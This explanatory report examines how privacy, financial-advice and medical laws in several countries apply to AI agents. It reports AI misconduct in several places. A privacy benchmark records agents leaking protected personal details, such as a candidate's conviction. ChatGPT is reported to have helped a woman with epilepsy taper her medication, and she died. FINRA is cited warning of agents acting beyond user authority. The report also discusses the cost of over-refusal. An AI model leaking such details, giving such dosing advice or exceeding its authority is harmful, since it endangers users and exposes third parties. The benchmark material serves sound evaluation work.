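5. Lists are therefore useless, and the law should regulate how people use data, according to the harm and risk involved.

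If Solove is right, lists of sensitive data protect too much when they cover inferences. A legislator could avoid this by protecting only stated facts, as in the leaked Omnibus draft. But that would protect too little, because the courier company could then keep its conclusion about the clinic visits on file and use it when deciding on promotions.

Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri share much of this worry in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), but they want to keep the category. They expect that as computers improve, a definition based only on context would make nearly all data sensitive. They would mainly ask whether an organisation processes data in order to learn a sensitive trait, and use context as a backstop when the danger is obvious regardless of purpose.

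There is good evidence that sensitive information can be inferred from ordinary data. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers. Given the likes of one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that 5% of men are gay and that the model is set to find 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of other men, which is about what such accuracy allows. Around five in six of the men it flags would be straight. The data "reveal" a trait only by making it more probable, so whether almost everything needs protection depends on how much probability the law requires. The EU's Court has not set a figure, and under its ruling on Meta a wrong conclusion is as sensitive as a right one. The argument is therefore stronger against current EU law than against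 lists in general, because a legislature could set a threshold.

An advantage of lists is that they are predictable when data state a trait outright. An engineer can read Article 9 and build a check for diagnoses and party membership before deploying the agent, whereas nobody can write down every harmful use in advance. Lists are less predictable for inferred data, and even the Advocate General and the judges disagreed over pharmacy orders.

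Lists are also easier to enforce. In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It treated the fact that someone used Grindr as data about sexual orientation, and did not have to prove that an advertiser had exposed or harmed anyone. Under a rule based on harm, a regulator might have to wait for an injury or argue about how likely one was. But this advantage shrinks as the category grows. If every family policy contains special-category data, regulators will have to choose which breaches to pursue, and companies will again have to guess which ones those will be.

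Considering purpose could keep the category of sensitive information small. CIPL would apply the special rules based on actual use, intent and risk of harm, not whenever a sensitive detail is present. This works well for an example from Verfassungsblog (2025), a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital. The address may suggest that the customer is a patient, but the restaurant needs it only to deliver the food, and it would be odd to treat the restaurant like an advertising company that builds profiles of millions of people.

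A purpose test is a poor safeguard when an agent has a memory. The address may resurface in a different task, like the note about Clara's illness, even if nobody intended this when the agent stored it. Outsiders also find a company's purpose harder to check than the contents of its files. A purpose test could work for agents only if they recorded why they obtained each item and checked again before using it for something else.

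The argument against lists of sensitive information applies only when a list is the sole test. Lists are still useful, because a stated diagnosis is easy to recognise and usually deserves care whatever anyone plans to do with it. Bookings, preferences and patterns of movement are harder cases, and current agents handle them worst.

### How agents handle context

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pass on details they should not, using AgentCIScope, a set of 936 office tasks published in October 2026. Each task takes place in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, which hold such details alongside the information the agent needs. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email telling a manager where the candidates stand. The documents include a note that one candidate has a minor criminal conviction, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra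 put the note in the email.

To decide what counts as a leak, the researchers chose protected details from 39 types of information. A language model judged each detail in three roles: someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a detail only if all three found its disclosure improper. They also had a model check each case against a legal text. The agents did not see the rules or the verdicts. No task explicitly required a protected detail, but the instructions made it tempting to include one, for example by requesting "source wording" or a self-contained briefing.

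The team tested twelve combinations of a language model and a framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. Five of them show the range:

| Framework and model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
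| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All twelve completed more than 93% of the tasks, so being good at office work did not mean they would avoid leaks. The same model leaked noticeably more in one framework than in another, so a deployer cannot rely on testing the model alone. A single run without leaks is also weak evidence of safety, because repeating a task five times exposed leaks that did not appear in the first run.

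Guo and colleagues first ran every candidate task on a separate agent and kept only those in which it leaked. This selection makes the test demanding, so leak rates in ordinary work should be lower than these.

On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the American social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. The better agents also guarded passwords well. Agents broke the GDPR's general rules on processing more often than Article 9, which covers special categories of data such as health. This suggests that they have learned to recognise the conventional categories of sensitive data but give less weight to who receives other information.

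The figure for preferences may be somewhat too high. A person who checked a sample of the rules agreed with 148 of 157 decisions to protect a detail, but thought it fine to tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences, since this could improve the service. The rules come only from the GDPR and six American statutes, so the scores do not measure how agents handle information that only Kenyan or Chinese law classes as sensitive.

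Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models, and found that eight had replaced its idea of privacy with a different one, such as secrecy, sharing as little as possible, or obeying a statute. They insist that laws are not the same as privacy norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, and communities' privacy norms differ in ways that statutes do not record.

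Much of this applies to AgentCIScope, which measures "leakage" and draws its rules from statutes. Its three invented personalities were meant to bring in social expectations, but a single language model played all of them, and no survey of real people supports their answers. The objection matters less to an insurer that wants to avoid fines, because a GDPR breach is worth finding even if it doesn't break a social norm.

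A less excusable gap in AgentCIScope's design is that its rules have no separate entry for the condition of transmission. Each rule names the subject, the type of information and the recipients who must not get it. The test therefore cannot easily show whether an agent would treat the pharmacy receipt differently if the customer's employer had asked for it in order to reimburse her and had promised to delete it afterwards.

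## Financial claims and advice

When the customer in the insurance example asks where to invest her payout, the agent may need a licence to answer, even if its answer is accurate. Countries license financial advisers because a bad recommendation can cost people their savings and the adviser may earn a commission on it.

ChatGPT, Claude and Muse are among the AI tools entering personal finance, according to Cohen's *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (2026). PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found more than a quarter of consumers trust AI for financial advice, although that advice comes without the usual protections.

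### From a market fact to a trade

An agent can do five different things with a financial product such as a bond fund:

1. state a market fact: "The fund closed at 102 yesterday";
2. explain the product in general: "Bond funds usually lose value when interest rates rise";
3. promote it: "Our award-winning fund is open to new investors";
4. recommend it to a particular person: "This fund would suit your payout";
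5. execute the trade, by buying units in the fund.

Stating a price does not normally require a licence, but a false statement can be an offence. Article 56 of China's Securities Law forbids anyone from fabricating or spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the market. A person can break Singapore's Securities and Futures Act by spreading materially false information without caring whether it is true, if the information is likely to move a price or induce others to trade. An agent that invented a profit warning and posted it online could expose the company behind it to liability under either law.

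A financial promotion can reach millions of people without being tailored to the needs of any of them. Many countries regulate promotions mainly through rules on honesty and disclosure, but Britain is stricter and generally lets a business invite people to invest only if it is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the invitation.

Executing trades for others usually requires a broker's or similar licence, separate from any permission to advise. China goes further and forbids investment consultancies to trade on a client's behalf, so an agent that both chose and bought a fund for a client would combine two jobs that Chinese law separates.

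A fact can also become part of a recommendation. A message that a share has reached €50 is normally just information, but not if the agent has already told the customer to sell at €50.

### The European test

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a business generally needs authorisation to give investment advice. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), from the EU's securities regulator, breaks the definition into five tests. A service is investment advice only if it meets all five:

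1. The firm makes a recommendation and does not merely give information.
2. The recommendation concerns a transaction in a particular financial instrument, such as a share or a fund.
3. The firm presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on the person's circumstances.
4. The firm does not address it exclusively to the public.
5. The person receives it as an investor or as an investor's agent.

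The briefing sets out what supervisors expect, though it is not binding. It applies to automated tools that deal with clients. A recommendation can be implicit, as in "people like you tend to buy this product". Naming three funds as equally suitable also counts as a recommendation, and so does advising someone to keep a fund she already owns. The definition applies whether or not the client pays.

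Advice to prefer bonds to shares is usually only "generic advice", because it names no particular investment. A comparison website can also avoid giving regulated advice if it lets users filter products by features they have chosen themselves. An AI agent can easily end up giving regulated advice, because a customer who doesn't know which features she wants will ask it to choose for her.

Even an authorised agent could not recommend a fund straight from the insurance file. A firm must first ask about the client's knowledge and experience, her finances and ability to bear losses, and her objectives, including how much risk she accepts. The file includes her bank balance but not her attitude to risk. The agent would therefore need to learn more about her to meet the suitability rules, while data protection law requires it to read no more than it needs.

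Recommendations to the public fall under different rules. Anyone who recommends EU shares or bonds to a broad audience, even from outside the EU, may have to disclose their identity and any conflicts of interest. *ESMA updates briefing on definition of investment advice* (2023), a notice from the Dutch regulator AFM, says influencers can also use ESMA's tests to assess whether they are giving investment advice.

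### The American test and the publisher's exclusion

American law starts with a broader definition. Under the Investment Advisers Act, an investment adviser is anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The advice can be given in person or in publications, and it need not be personalized. Advisers must register unless an exemption applies, and California has its own licensing requirement.

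The U.S. Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation" from its definition of an investment adviser. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's firm over his criminal convictions, then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered the newsletters, because Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice.

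An AI company could argue that its chatbot is a publisher too. That is plausible for a daily market summary that every subscriber receives, but much weaker for an agent that reads one customer's file and gives her advice about her money that no one else receives.

According to commentary on a state securities act, published by the Maine Legislature, the exclusion is meant to cover websites only if they are genuine publications of general and regular circulation. The commentary cites *SEC v. Park* (2000), in which a court refused to dismiss the SEC's complaint against a website whose operator had allegedly taken undisclosed payments to promote a company's stock. An agent that recommends funds in return for hidden commissions would have the same problem, even if it sent everyone the same list.

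### South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria

South Africa's Financial Advisory and Intermediary Services Act defines advice as any financial recommendation, guidance or proposal made to one or more clients, by any means or medium, about matters such as buying or investing in a financial product. A business that regularly gives such advice needs a licence. The regulator's competence rules also cover "automated advice", which an algorithm gives without a person's direct involvement.

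The FAIS Act counts bank deposits and insurance policies as financial products. An agent in Johannesburg that tells a customer to put her money in a fixed deposit at a named bank is therefore giving advice. In Berlin the same recommendation would normally fall outside MiFID II's definition of advice, because an ordinary deposit is not a financial instrument.

The first three steps on the scale can fall outside South Africa's definition of advice. The Act excludes objective information about a product, factual descriptions and the display of promotional material. It also excludes an analysis of a product, unless the analysis implies that a transaction suits the client's needs.

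Kenya's Capital Markets Act requires a licence for anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay, and for people who regularly issue analyses or reports on securities. A paid newsletter may therefore need a licence even if it never addresses a particular reader.

Nigeria replaced its securities statute with the Investments and Securities Act 2025. The Act still requires people who carry on securities business to register. It also gives the securities regulator authority over digital assets and expressly bans Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones. An agent that recommends a crypto token to someone in Lagos can no longer assume that securities law doesn't apply.

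### Four Asian approaches

Singapore's Financial Advisers Act covers advice on investment products given directly or through publications, electronic or otherwise. A business that gives such advice needs a licence or an exemption. Since March 2026, guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore have also set standards for financial institutions' digital advertising, including through influencers.

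India regulates personal investment advice and public recommendations separately. Its rules on investment advisers exclude advice given in media widely available to the public, but research analysts must register under other rules before they publish recommendations to buy or sell.

India has also restricted financial education. In January 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, said that people who only educate investors must not use market prices from the previous three months when discussing a named security in a way that suggests a forecast or recommendation. An educational agent could therefore break this rule by using yesterday's share price as an example.

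China requires approval for securities consulting. This includes paid analysis and forecasts as well as personal suggestions, whether given in a lecture, in the press or over a network. A 2022 code of conduct also requires livestreamers to hold relevant qualifications before they discuss finance. General commentary can therefore need a licence or qualification in China that it would not need in the EU.

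South Korea's rules on investment advice depend on the channel. A business that gives individual advice must register, whereas one that sells the same tips to all its subscribers used to have to notify the regulator only. Since August 2024, only registered advisers may give paid investment advice through online channels that let customers reply. This matters for AI agents because users can always reply to them.

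### "This is not financial advice"

Companies often attach a notice saying that an answer is information, not advice. The argument for such notices is strongest in the EU, where the definition of advice depends partly on how a firm presents a product. If an insurer tells a customer that its AI agent has not considered what suits her, she has less reason to believe that it has.

ESMA accepts that a notice can help in doubtful cases. For example, a client who has received recommendations from a firm may later ask it only for information, and a notice can make clear which she is getting. But if the firm says that a product would suit her needs, adding "this is not advice" is unlikely to stop the statement from counting as advice, because the test is how a reasonable observer would understand the whole communication.

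A firm also cannot avoid the definition by collecting information and then claiming to ignore it. If the agent has just discussed the customer's bank balance and children with her, she can reasonably expect its next suggestion to take them into account. It would be different if she had given the details years earlier for a mortgage and now used a separate service that only carried out her orders.

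In the United States, the Advisers Act voids any agreement in which a client waives the Act's protections, so an adviser cannot avoid its duties under the Act by having customers click "I understand that this is not advice". South Korea requires businesses that sell general tips to state that they do not give individual advice, but the statement does not allow them to answer paying customers' questions online.

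A notice works only when the answer is close to plain information. A firm that does not want to give advice has to change what its agent says. ESMA expects such a firm to have suitable controls and to make sure the designers of its online systems know which services it should not provide.

### Agents that trade and pay

In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the agent can see all of the customer's accounts, balances and past orders, but can trade only with money she has put in a separate account. She can approve each order or let the agent trade without asking. Robinhood's terms treat the agent's decisions as hers and make her bear the losses.

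Those terms divide the losses between Robinhood and its customer but do not settle whether the agent is giving investment advice. If it is, the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool to users, and LexBlog expects years of litigation over which. Some trading offences also depend on intent. "Spoofing", for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it, and that intent is hard to prove if no human formed it.

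SEC Chairman Paul Atkins says in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. This principle covers the insurer, which chose its own agent, but it is less clear how it applies to Robinhood, whose customers bring theirs. Members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues asked the SEC whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and when the agent's developer must register. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all sell at once.

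PaymentsJournal's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Buy Stocks for Users* reports that Robinhood's chief legal officer, Daniel Gallagher, has complained that AI companies can give personalised investment advice without facing the rules that bind brokers and registered advisers. Robinhood has a commercial interest in seeing its rivals regulated, but Foster and Sherman worry about the same regulatory gap.

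The SEC has not closed this gap with a specific rule. In 2025 it withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software. Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* reports that the agency now focuses on whether firms have proper procedures for monitoring AI. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, suggested that agents could explain fund documents to small investors (Orrick, 2026). This is the second step on the scale, but Daly also asked whether such a model would count as marketing or have to register as an adviser, according to JD Supra. By October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

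FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give. European supervisors have seen few such cases. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) found that 87% of the uses firms reported were purely internal and that only two involved automated investment advice.

Since February 2025, India has held firms regulated by SEBI, its securities regulator, solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them. In November 2025, Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents and make a financial institution's board and senior management responsible for oversight. Both approaches apply to regulated firms, so neither clearly covers a foreign developer whose general-purpose agent a customer uses directly.

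American rules protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not against transfers by someone they gave account access, unless they have told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If it does, a customer who gave her agent access might have to pay for a purchase she never wanted.

An agent's provider may also have a financial interest in what the agent recommends. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that New York regulators want to know who pays for AI assistants' recommendations of credit cards and bank accounts. These products are not normally securities, so the Advisers Act would not usually require the provider to disclose such payments.

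### The payout in four cities

The insurer's agent could give the customer one of three answers, each more specific than the last:

- **General:** "Bonds usually vary less in price than shares, and a savings account avoids that risk."
- **Personal:** "You will need this money within two years, so buy bonds and avoid shares."
- **Specific:** "Put your whole payout into this bond fund", followed by the fund's name.

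The table assumes that the insurer holds only an insurance licence and regularly gives such answers as part of a paid service.

| Answer | Nairobi | Berlin | Seoul | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Personal | Probably needs a licence | Usually lawful, as generic advice | Probably needs registration | Probably needs registration |
| Specific | Needs a licence | Needs authorisation | Needs registration | Needs registration |

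The law on the personal answer differs between the cities because MiFID II regulates advice only if it concerns a particular financial instrument, and the other three laws don't clearly have this requirement. SEC staff have long held that advice about securities in general can make someone an investment adviser. South Korea's definition includes judgments about which type of product to buy. Even in Berlin, the personal answer becomes part of regulated advice if the agent then names a fund.

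The insurer has a better defence if it doesn't charge for the answer. The Kenyan and American definitions require remuneration or compensation, and South Korea may exempt free advice that is incidental to another business. In the EU, free advice still counts as investment advice, but MiFID II exempts advice given in the course of another profession without specific payment. An insurer could try to rely on this exemption, although choosing funds is not obviously part of settling a claim.

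A commission from the fund would undermine this defence in all four cities. SEC staff, for instance, count any economic benefit as compensation, whoever pays it. The defence would also not normally let the agent buy the fund for her, because executing trades for customers requires separate permission.

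## Medical claims and advice

The customer in the insurance example also asks whether she should stop taking a medicine. Three kinds of law could apply to the agent's answer. The software may count as a medical device, which has to meet safety rules before a company can sell it. Giving the answer may count as practising medicine, which most countries reserve for licensed people. The answer may also count as an advertisement for a treatment, and many countries restrict these even when they are true.

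### One drug, four outputs

Whether medical device law applies depends on the product and what its maker intends it to do. Laws on medical practice apply to what someone does for a particular patient, so moving from general facts to personal advice matters here, as it does in finance. Advertising law applies to statements that promote a treatment. The table shows how the law usually treats four things that software might do with an epilepsy drug, though details vary between countries.

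| Output | Medical device? | Practising medicine? | Advertising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats the package leaflet's warning about stopping suddenly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Hospital software reads brain-wave recordings and warns a doctor of seizures | Yes | No, because the doctor treats the patient | No |
| A general-purpose agent tells a user to cut her dose by a set amount each week | Disputed, if the provider says the agent is not for medical use | Probably, if the law applies to software | No |
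| A pharmacy's agent posts that the drug "ends seizures for good", with a link to buy it | No | No | Yes |

### When software is a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress made an exception in 2016 for some software that supports health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the federal regulator of drugs and devices, explains the four conditions for this exception. The software must meet all of them:

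1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

An agent that advises patients fails the third condition. The FDA says that software which makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and gives the example of a program that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose. Not every health app needs approval, however. The guidance is not binding, the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for many low-risk functions, and another exception covers general wellness software such as an exercise planner. But JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that a company's labels or marketing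 claims can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight if they suggest clinical decision-making.

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device rules, but the EU has no equivalent exception. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions among the functions that can fall outside device law when a health professional receives them. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2017 that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. A company could therefore sell the same alert to hospitals in Los Angeles as ordinary software but need device certification for it in Berlin.

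Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale. It is in the strictest class, III, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

AI that needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. For high-risk systems outside regulated products, such as software that sets health insurance prices, they agreed to move the date from August 2026 to December 2027. The postponement does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

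### Who may practise medicine

California defines diagnosis broadly, and its definition may or may not cover software. Since January 2026, the state has also forbidden AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed professional.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for administration but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) compares the Act with recent efforts in Utah and Colorado.

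The Act is less clear about what applies when a user tells a general-purpose agent that she cannot cope. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. The Act also exempts public self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. A provider could argue that its agent qualifies for this exemption, though a private conversation about one person's troubles is not much like public self-help material.

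States also differ on prescriptions. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors check the first renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each renewal.

China's 2022 rules on online medical care ban the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically and require the doctor who saw the patient to write the prescription. They also allow AI software to assist in a consultation but not to replace the doctor. Similarly, India's 2020 telemedicine guidelines allow AI to support a registered doctor but not to counsel patients or prescribe. Both sets of rules concern organised online care, and it is less clear whether they cover a general-purpose agent whose user mentions a rash.

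Germany, South Africa and Kenya rely mainly on older licensing laws. In Germany, anyone who diagnoses or treats illness as a business needs a medical licence or a special permit. South Africa's Health Professions Act and Kenya's Medical Practitioners and Dentists Act forbid unregistered people to practise. To use these laws against the company behind an AI agent, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the company was practising medicine through the agent. That would be easier to argue if the company sold a "digital doctor" than if a customer asked an insurer's claims agent an unexpected medical question.

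### When a true statement is an unlawful advertisement

Drug companies in the United States may advertise prescription medicines directly to the public if they balance the benefits with the risks. EU countries must ban such advertising, except for approved vaccination campaigns. A sponsored message in an agent's answer that suggests asking a doctor about a named prescription drug could therefore be legal in Los Angeles but illegal in Berlin.

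It is harder to say when an unsponsored answer is an advertisement. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that a person who spreads information about a medicine can be advertising it, even if he is unpaid and has no connection to the manufacturer. In 2011 it held that a drug maker could put a medicine's package leaflet online, unaltered, for people who looked for it, but that selecting or rewriting the information for promotional purposes would be advertising.

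An agent nearly always rewrites what it finds, so it cannot rely on the leaflet ruling as safely as a website can. Its best defence is that it answered a question and had no promotional purpose. That defence weakens if the agent recommends one brand without being asked, and it probably fails if the provider earns a commission on the sale.

India's Drugs and Magic Remedies (Objectionable Advertisements) Act of 1954 forbids anyone to take part in publishing an advertisement that suggests using a drug to diagnose, treat or prevent any condition on a list that includes cancer, diabetes and epilepsy. The ban applies even if the drug works. "Advertisement" covers documents, spoken announcements and anything sent by light, sound or smoke, which is broad enough to include a social media post. A private reply to one user fits the definition less well. The Act exempts genuine scientific works and material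 sent confidentially to doctors.

China generally limits advertisements for prescription drugs to approved professional journals, and it bans medical advertisements from promising a cure or citing a cure rate. South Africa allows public advertising only for medicines in its two lowest schedules, which pharmacies or shops can sell without a prescription. Nigeria bans public advertising of prescription medicines and requires its drug regulator's approval for other medicine advertisements. An agent writing marketing copy for a pharmacy chain in several of these countries would have to check how each country classifies each medicine, because a drug can require a prescription in one country but not in another.

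### "Should I stop taking this?"

Bowen Wan, a woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT a question like the customer's. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), the chatbot helped her reduce her daily dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 mg towards zero, and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors told the newspaper that this was unsafe. Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

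Her parents sued OpenAI in California in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has yet tested their claim that the reduced dose contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). A Florida man who says ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him has also accused OpenAI of unlicensed practice (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

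These suits raise the question of whether a company can practise medicine through software, which the licensing laws leave open. A court could rule that it can't, because only a person can practise. The families could still argue under product liability law that ChatGPT was defective, whether or not it was acting as a doctor.

In the United States, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws on October 14, 2026, an approach that requires no ruling on devices or licences. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's complaint alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. The main legal claim is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over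 alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

California followed in November by suing OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). None of these cases has produced a ruling on medical advice. But a provider that has avoided calling its product a medical device still faces real risk under consumer protection law, because a general promise of safety can be deceptive even if the product has no medical purpose.

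In all four cities, the insurer's agent can pass on the leaflet's warning about stopping the medicine, urge the customer to speak to her doctor or pharmacist first, and tell her which symptoms need urgent help. If it tells her to stop, or works out a schedule of smaller doses for her, it is probably doing a doctor's job in all four.

Much of what she might want falls between these cases. Suppose the agent compares her receipts and warns her that two medicines should not be taken together. In Berlin, a function designed to do this is probably a medical device. It probably is in Los Angeles too, because the warning goes to a patient, though the FDA might choose not to enforce the rules. In South Korea, health ministry guidelines allow businesses that offer health services without a medical licence to remind people to take medicine as prescribed and to use official health information, but not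 to diagnose or prescribe. An agent in Seoul would therefore do best to quote an official warning and let a pharmacist decide what it means for her treatment. In Nairobi, the main uncertainty is whether the licensing law covers software.

### A question about abortion

If the customer instead asks how she can end a pregnancy, the agent has to deal with laws that differ on the treatment itself as well as on advice and advertising.

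Germany restricted information about abortion separately from abortion itself. Doctors could perform abortions without punishment under certain conditions, but until 2022 they could not publicly advertise them. The ban covered even plain information. In 2017 a court fined the doctor Kristina Hänel €6,000 because her website told patients that she offered abortions and how to get details. Parliament repealed the provision in 2022 but kept a ban on misleading abortion advertisements. An AI agent in Germany can now name clinics and explain the rules, including the compulsory counselling.

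Kenya's constitution forbids abortion unless a trained health professional believes that the woman needs emergency treatment or that her life or health is in danger, or another law permits it. An agent helping a customer in Nairobi can explain these exceptions, but it cannot tell her that she qualifies, because a health professional must make that judgment. Ordering abortion pills for her would be riskier than explaining the law, because Kenya's penal code makes it a crime to supply drugs knowing they will be used for an unlawful abortion.

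In the United States, abortion is lawful in California and almost entirely banned in some other states, but the constitutional protection of speech limits how far those states can restrict information about it. In *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Virginia newspaper editor who had printed an advertisement for abortions in New York, where they were legal. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked Idaho from enforcing a ban on "recruiting" minors for abortions, because it could have punished people for giving information and encouragement, but let the state enforce the same law's bans on transporting and hiding minors.

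In India, by contrast, abortion is legal under conditions set by a 1971 statute, but the 1954 advertising law forbids advertisements for drugs that cause miscarriage. A pharmacy's AI agent could therefore break the law by promoting a pill that a doctor can legally prescribe.

South Africa is more permissive. It allows abortion on request in the first twelve weeks and requires staff to tell a woman who requests an abortion about her rights.

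A filter that blocked the word "abortion" wherever abortion is restricted would therefore withhold lawful answers, including an explanation of the Kenyan exception that could matter to a woman in danger. It would also fail to distinguish explanations from actions an agent can take, such as booking the appointment, buying the pills or paying for someone else's journey, which laws against supplying or assisting are more likely to cover.

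### Health products that stop at the border

Some companies have dealt with these differences by offering health products only in certain countries. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 but excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and users could connect medical records only in the United States. The same month, Anthropic let Claude subscribers connect health records, also only in the United States, and Microsoft began offering Copilot Health there in March.

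OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for the exclusions. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* points to the GDPR's strict conditions for health data and to the possibility that the product would count as a medical device in the EU. OpenAI describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and both American and European device law depend on intended use. That wording is not decisive, because the EU regulation also takes the maker's promotional material into account, and OpenAI promotes the product as a way to understand test results. Explaining what a cholesterol figure means would probably not make the product a medical device, but telling the user which drug to take for it would.

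The regional exclusion covered only ChatGPT Health, so people in excluded regions could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week already put health questions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT Health keeps its conversations and memories apart from other chats, and OpenAI does not train its models on them. A user in Berlin who pasted a blood test into ordinary ChatGPT did not get that separation, so in this respect the regional limit did more to reduce OpenAI's exposure to European law than to protect European users.

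### What a refusal costs

If an agent refuses medical questions in every country to be safe, most of the harm falls on people who have no other source of advice. A customer in Berlin can walk to a pharmacy instead, but in rural Kenya the nearest doctor may be hours away. Germany has roughly 45 doctors for every 10,000 people, and Kenya has two or three.

The case for answering has become stronger as AI has improved. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, like a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians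 47%.

The comparison on the difficult cases makes the system look somewhat better than it should, because hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, who did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in an earlier study, also in *Science*, that included real emergency patients.

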